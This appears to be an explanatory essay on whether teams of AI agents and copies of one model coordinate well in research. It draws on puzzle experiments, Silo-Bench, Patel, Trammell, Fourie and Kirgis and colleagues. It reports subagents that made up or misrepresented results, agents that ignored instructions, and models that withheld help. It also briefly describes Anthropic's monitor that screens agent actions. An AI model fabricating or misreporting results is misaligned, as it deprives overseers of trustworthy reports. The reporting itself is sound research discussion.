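Among the 11 models in the puzzle experiments, the loss fell steadily as the models became more capable. The weakest lost about half of what they could do alone. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone, and two copies of it averaged 0.93, a loss of about 6 percent. On schedules and other assignments, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better than the same models alone. A partner can help a model notice its own mistakes, and here that benefit seems to have outweighed the difficulty of coordinating.

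A pair of one strong and one weak model also scored higher than the average of the two would suggest. GPT-5 paired with GPT-4.1-nano scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model sent the first message, while two copies of GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35. The stronger model apparently made up for much of the weaker model's poor performance.

The coordination loss may not disappear. The mazes in Sun and colleagues' examples are only seven squares wide, and GPT-5 could solve nearly every puzzle alone. Its copies might lose more with larger mazes or with facts that are harder to describe. In Silo-Bench, the strongest of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded only 37 percent of the time on average, falling from 61 percent with two agents to 18 percent with a hundred.

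Better models may also benefit less from working in teams. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of cases alone and a team of its copies succeeds in 45 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points. If a later model succeeds in 90 percent alone, a team can add at most 10 points, even if it coordinates better. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration*, a 2026 journal article by Kim and colleagues, makes the same point in its title. As models improve, the coordination loss and the benefit of teamwork could therefore both shrink.

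A capable agent may also fail to cooperate. Sun and colleagues cite *More capable, less cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), which examines cases where language models fail to collaborate even though helping has no downside for them. If an agent doesn't pass on what its partner needs, the loss may look like a misunderstanding, but understanding the task better would not necessarily fix it. In the puzzle experiments, the instruction to ask questions may have helped partly because sharing no longer depended on agents volunteering information.

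None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra or the other frontier models of late 2026. The newest models in the puzzle experiments included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newest in Kim and colleagues' main comparison were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Silo-Bench tested no closed models. The loss declined among earlier models, which is a reason to expect newer ones to lose less on the same puzzles, but nobody has shown how much less, or whether this would hold for teams of fifty.

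### Tasks too large for one agent

To measure the coordination loss, researchers need tasks that one agent can do alone, so that they can compare the team with a single agent. These tasks understate the case for using many agents because they don't require more than one. In Silo-Bench, an agent's share of the data averaged about 312 tokens, so the data for a hundred agents would typically total about 31,000. Each model could take in 128,000 tokens at a time, so people wouldn't normally divide such a task among a hundred agents.

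People have more reason to use several agents when the material doesn't fit into one context window. Suppose a company wants to find the 100 clauses in 5,000 contracts that conflict with a new law, and a model can read only 1,000 contracts at a time. The model would find 90 of the clauses if it could read all the contracts at once, but it finds only 18 if it reads a fifth of them. Five copies that divide the contracts still find about 65, even if they miss 28 percent of the 90 because of poor coordination.

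One copy could also read the contracts in five batches and keep notes. This would avoid misunderstandings between copies, but it would take about five times as long, and the copy would have to rely on its notes for earlier batches. If a clause in the first batch matters only because of something in the fifth, the copy may have left it out of its notes, just as another copy might have left it out of a message.

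## Whether copies of one model would avoid these costs in research

Dwarkesh Patel expects future copies of a model to share what they know with almost no loss. In his 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like*, he imagines a company in which AI systems do all the work, including the management, and can do practically anything a person can. He says he is only 25 percent sure that such companies will work roughly as he describes.

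### Patel's automated company

Patel argues that a company with one excellent AI engineer could run a million copies of it and pay for the training only once, so it could afford to train that engineer to doctorate level in every relevant field. It could also copy whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of an AI version of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers and review every change to its code. The copies would all have the same aims, so Patel expects the usual conflicts between a company and its employees to disappear. He thinks the conflict with shareholders would get worse, because shareholders would know far less than the AI running their company.

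Copying a worker does not give the other copies what each one later learns on the job. Patel expects a central model to absorb these lessons through written summaries, exchanges of internal representations (the patterns of numbers a model computes as it works), or changes to its weights. He says the result would be "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." People need years to teach one another their trades, and he thinks AI companies could grow much larger than human ones because they would avoid this delay.

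Even so, Patel expects AI workers to specialize. Facts take up few of a model's weights, and he notes that a small model already knows more about both particle physics and leaking drains than any non-expert. He therefore thinks specialized versions of a model would share most of their facts. But complex skills and tacit knowledge seem to take up many more weights, so he expects versions to differ in these. If he is right, his company will still have specialists whose work has to fit together.

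Patel's essay is about models much more capable than current ones, whose failures therefore can't refute it. But the ways of sharing knowledge he describes already exist in some form, so we can separate what works now from what he hopes will work.

### Four ways to share what a copy has learned

Exchanging text is the best-tested method. Copies can already finish a job together by sending each other messages, though with the losses seen in the puzzle experiments. Better models lost less, but the idea that the loss will fall to nearly zero on large research projects is a conjecture.

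A copy could avoid leaving anything out by sending everything it has read. Because the weights are the same, a second copy that reads the same text will be in nearly the same state as the first. But the text takes up space in the second copy's context window. If ten copies have each read 100,000 different tokens, one copy would have to read a million to have all their information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, put the capacity of recent models at roughly 200,000 to a million tokens. A hundred such copies would have read ten million, which exceeds that capacity, so they would have to choose what to leave out.

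Shared memory, such as files, databases and logs of experiments, gets around part of this limit. A model can search a collection far larger than its context window and read only what seems relevant. This works well when the model knows what to look for. It is less certain that copies can accumulate experience this way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could keep notes on lessons from a complex board game but still hadn't improved after 30 attempts.

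Direct, lossless exchange of internal representations between models is still a conjecture, which Patel supports with an analogy rather than an experiment. The layers of a single model already pass such representations to one another, and he expects separate models to do the same. But a single model can fail two-hop questions even with this exchange between its layers, so perfect transmission would not guarantee that the receiving copy used what it received. Patel also suggests in a footnote that copies may do better to communicate in words or other symbols, since having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight.

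Retraining is another way to pool what copies learn. Developers can already train a model's next version on records from many copies, much as carmakers train self-driving software on data from whole fleets. But the two-hop experiments suggest that retraining can put every copy's findings into one model without enabling it to connect them. Patel goes further and imagines a central model that constantly reabsorbs what its copies have learned, perhaps through targeted changes that add a single insight to the weights. His essay doesn't show that this would work reliably.

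### Which costs disappear

Copies avoid some of the costs of a human team entirely, while other costs arise whenever several workers share a job.

| Cost in a human team | For copies of one model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | Vanishes | Developers train the model once and copy its weights |
| Specialized jargon | Vanishes among identical copies | Every copy knows the same terms from every field |
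| Conflicting aims | May shrink | Copies have no careers or budgets to protect, but may have different instructions or fail to help |
| Separate contexts | Remain | Each copy has read different files and messages |
| Checking | Remains | Copies make mistakes and sometimes misreport results |
| Waiting | Remains | Some steps need the results of earlier ones |
| New local findings | Remain | A new result is not in the weights, and only one copy may have seen it |

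Brynjolfsson and Hitzig revisit Hayek's argument against central planning to examine the problem of local knowledge. They argue that AI weakens both reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot, because it can record much of what only those people used to know and it lets headquarters consider more of this information at once.

In their model, central control is better if coordination makes local managers' efforts valuable enough. Suppose a company has ten branches, and managers working alone can achieve half the value they could achieve with headquarters. If headquarters can keep track of only five branches, central control is certain to be better once coordination multiplies the value of the managers' efforts by more than about 3.2. If it can keep track of all ten, a factor of about 1.6 is enough.

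This model fits cookie shops well. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters already used software to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to give away samples. The model fits research less well. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that AI may handle rare cases badly, and that local decisions may be better in times of innovation or uncertainty. A copy that gets an odd result can put it in a shared file within a second, but it must first realize that the result matters to a copy working on something else, and the other copy must look for it.

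### The gain from specialization also falls

Becker and Murphy did not apply their model to AI, but their formula for the best team size can illustrate what copying changes. It is

n* = (θ·A·H^γ / (β·λ))^(1/(β−θ)).

In the earlier hypothetical example, with A·H^γ = 10, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.25, the best team had 400 members. If copies can coordinate more easily than people, λ falls further and the best team grows.

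Copying also affects θ, the gain from time spent learning a task. Unlike a person, who has to learn a trade from the beginning, a copy starts with everything the model learned in training. It can still gain from concentrating on one program or set of data, so θ need not fall to zero. If θ falls to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the formula gives

(0.25·10 / 0.25)^(1/0.75) = 10^1.33,

or about 22. To bring the best team back to 400, λ would have to fall to about 0.028, a ninth of its previous value.

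All these values are invented, and holding A·H^γ at 10 is unrealistic for a model that starts with more knowledge than any person. If it were 100, the best team would have about 460 members, so the formula can't predict how large AI teams will be. But it shows that even if copies coordinate more easily than people, they need not divide their work more finely, because they also have less to gain from dividing it.

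Many copies can work at once even if the best team is small, because n* counts only the workers who divide one product among them. A thousand copies could form about 45 teams of 22, each with its own problem, or they could all work alone, as the agents behind OpenAI's mathematics release mostly did. A company can run thousands of such agents at once without any communication between them.

### How much research can go on at once

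Adding more agents doesn't always help, even if they never talk to each other. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that economists and AI forecasters have overlooked this limit. Two factories with the same equipment can make twice as many robots as one, but two laboratories that discover the same algorithm have produced little more than one would have. Additional researchers help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine it.

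Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, argues that research can't be divided without limit, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a robot factory needs five rounds of tests to find a better method, with 20 designs in each round and two days per test. One team testing one design at a time would take 200 days. Twenty teams would take ten days, and two thousand teams would take just as long, because each round depends on the one before. A good simulator could shorten the tests, but someone has to develop it first.

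The other reason is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Trammell expects this to be much easier for copies than for people, since copies can start with the same weights and context, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He therefore thinks automation could greatly increase the number of researchers who can usefully work at once, but he argues that this number would still be finite and that raising it further would take research.

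He calls the means of dividing and recombining research "parallelization technology." If it improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the limit won't matter. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole, progress can still accelerate indefinitely, though more slowly. If it only keeps up with steady growth, automation may speed up progress but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

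*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) places more weight on the number of researchers. In its model, more capable AI can take over more kinds of research, but only more efficient AI lets a given stock of chips run more automated researchers. If efficiency doesn't improve, the number of researchers is fixed and research can't sustain exponential growth. Trammell argues that having more researchers may not be enough either.

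Nobody knows how tight Trammell's limit is. He says researchers have barely studied it, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional agents mostly repeat work or get in one another's way. Silo-Bench ran a similar test with up to a hundred agents, but results from its sorting and counting tasks are weak evidence of how well research can be divided.

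### What happens to human teams

Copies might also reduce coordination costs by leaving fewer people to coordinate. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader supplies judgment while other members run experiments, write code and develop proofs. AI makes these tasks cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more work and may need more people for the tasks AI can't do. But AI also takes over a growing share of the tasks. Human teams therefore grow at first and may later shrink.

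Let r be the cost of having AI do a task, as a fraction of what a person would cost, and let e measure how strongly output responds to more execution. If AI can eventually do every task except the leader's, the team is largest when AI's share of the tasks reaches

(e − r) / (e(1 − r)).

With Fourie's benchmark values, e = 0.6 and r = 0.1, this is about 93 percent. By his equations, a laboratory that starts with ten members besides the leader would have about 22 when AI does half the tasks and 65 at the peak. The laboratory would shrink to about 42 when AI does 98 percent of the tasks, and only the leader would remain when AI does them all.

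At its peak, the laboratory would do about 88 times as much work as at the start, under the same leader. Fourie allows for the leader's limited attention but doesn't include a separate cost for checking AI's work or coordinating the copies that do it. Such costs would slow the laboratory's growth. If checking required people, it would also keep some of them employed.

Fourie forecasts that teams whose work AI can fully take over will peak in about 2027, or in 2028 if adoption takes time. He expects the first peaks in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science. He bases these dates on the length of task that models complete successfully half the time. This measure probably overstates how much work they can take over, because someone still has to check which attempts failed. If adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent, a peak occurs in only half of his simulations.

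The data do not yet confirm or refute the model. Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers and 36,186 of their preprints through 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors. He had expected none so early, because researchers began using coding agents widely only at the end of that year. The number of authors also doesn't measure how many copies of an AI model a laboratory uses.

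### Do identical copies think too much alike?

People in a research team can catch one another's mistakes partly because they think differently. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that breakthroughs will come from diverse groups of AI agents rather than from one very intelligent model. Diverse groups try more approaches and are slower to settle on a wrong answer. They can also leave careful checking to some members and risky ideas to others.

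Early studies seemed to show that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria were responsible. A few kept working on it and turned out to be right. If all those researchers had been copies of one model reading the same studies, they might well have all given up the bacterial explanation.

Shared blind spots also limit how much copies can gain from reviewing one another's work. Suppose a reviewer misses a fifth of the mistakes in a paper. Five reviewers who err independently would all miss only about three mistakes in 10,000. But if half the mistakes that a copy misses come from gaps in its training, every other copy will miss those too, so any number of copies will still miss at least a tenth of all mistakes.

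This is a good argument for using more than one model as a checker, but a weaker argument against copies in general. Someone who hires a hundred researchers will soon run out of people as good as the first, whereas the hundredth copy is as capable as the first. Copies that read different material can also reach different conclusions. Trammell agrees that today's copies are severely limited by their similarity, and says a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks further training could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones.

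Singer and Garzino Demo propose making agents differ by adding randomness to their output, telling them to reason like different specialists, or using models with different training data and designs. They are not quite consistent about the second method. They think a model that plays devil's advocate against itself will repeat its own errors, yet they expect agents built on one model to gain much of the benefit of diversity if some are told to reason like economists and others like political theorists. Different instructions may help copies search more widely, but they can't give them facts the model never learned.

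They also expect AI groups to avoid most of the friction in diverse human teams, because agents have no personal quarrels and are cheap to run in parallel. The puzzle experiments show that copies can coordinate badly even without quarrels. Models with different training may also understand some terms differently, and would then need some of the translation work that identical copies avoid.

### Two attempts at original research

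Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on two research questions whose answers were not yet public, each taken from an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in data given to models that analyze tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its use of the model, and additional money for computing. It could delegate work to subagents. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results.

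The agents managed all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers liked the agents' initial ideas, some of which resembled their own, but criticized the small or artificial data sets and the conclusions drawn from them.

Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent made up or misrepresented a result. The main agent caught all five because it had instructions to check its subagents' work. Checking was therefore still necessary even though the agents ran the same model.

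The main agents made poorer use of criticism. A subagent that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. For example, both the subagent and the reviewers objected that the main agent had hand-picked the character traits it studied. But the subagent listed such serious faults among many minor ones, and the main agent mostly added caveats and narrowed its claims without changing its plans.

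More copies would probably not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They could have started subagents with no record of the failed attempts to try another approach, but they rarely did. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents also forgot or ignored instructions over time, and both final papers exceeded the page limit. A single agent on a long project has to pass information to its own later context and can lose some of it.

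Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in a setting that coordinates several agents, and saw nearly all of the same failures. This agent found a more realistic data set, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to develop them.

The study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues had no access to Anthropic's strongest model, and they disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They did not compare teams with single agents, so the study doesn't measure coordination costs. Still, the poor choices of data and methods suggest that judgment was a greater obstacle than communication.

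Agents do much better when someone has already set the direction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced about 20 percent of the published results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. The agents in that test had the original code and data, so they didn't have to decide what was worth studying.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

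Companies already use copies on a large scale under human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's September 2026 announcement that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

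The figures show that a company can find work for tens of thousands of copies, but not that it can combine them into one large team. Anthropic did not say how many agents worked on the same problem or how much of their work overlapped. Thirty thousand agents that each fix a separate fault need far less coordination than thirty thousand that design one system together. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard way to measure such work, and that using AI to judge work done by AI has its own risks.

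All these agents also need supervision. An automatic monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. These checks are meant to catch dangerous behavior, so they do not show whether the research is good.

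People still have to judge much of the work. The Decoder reports that human review of code has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic, and connects this with Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the speed of the whole. If human review takes two days of a ten-day project, agents that did everything else instantly would still leave those two days, so the project could be at most five times as fast, however many copies worked on it.
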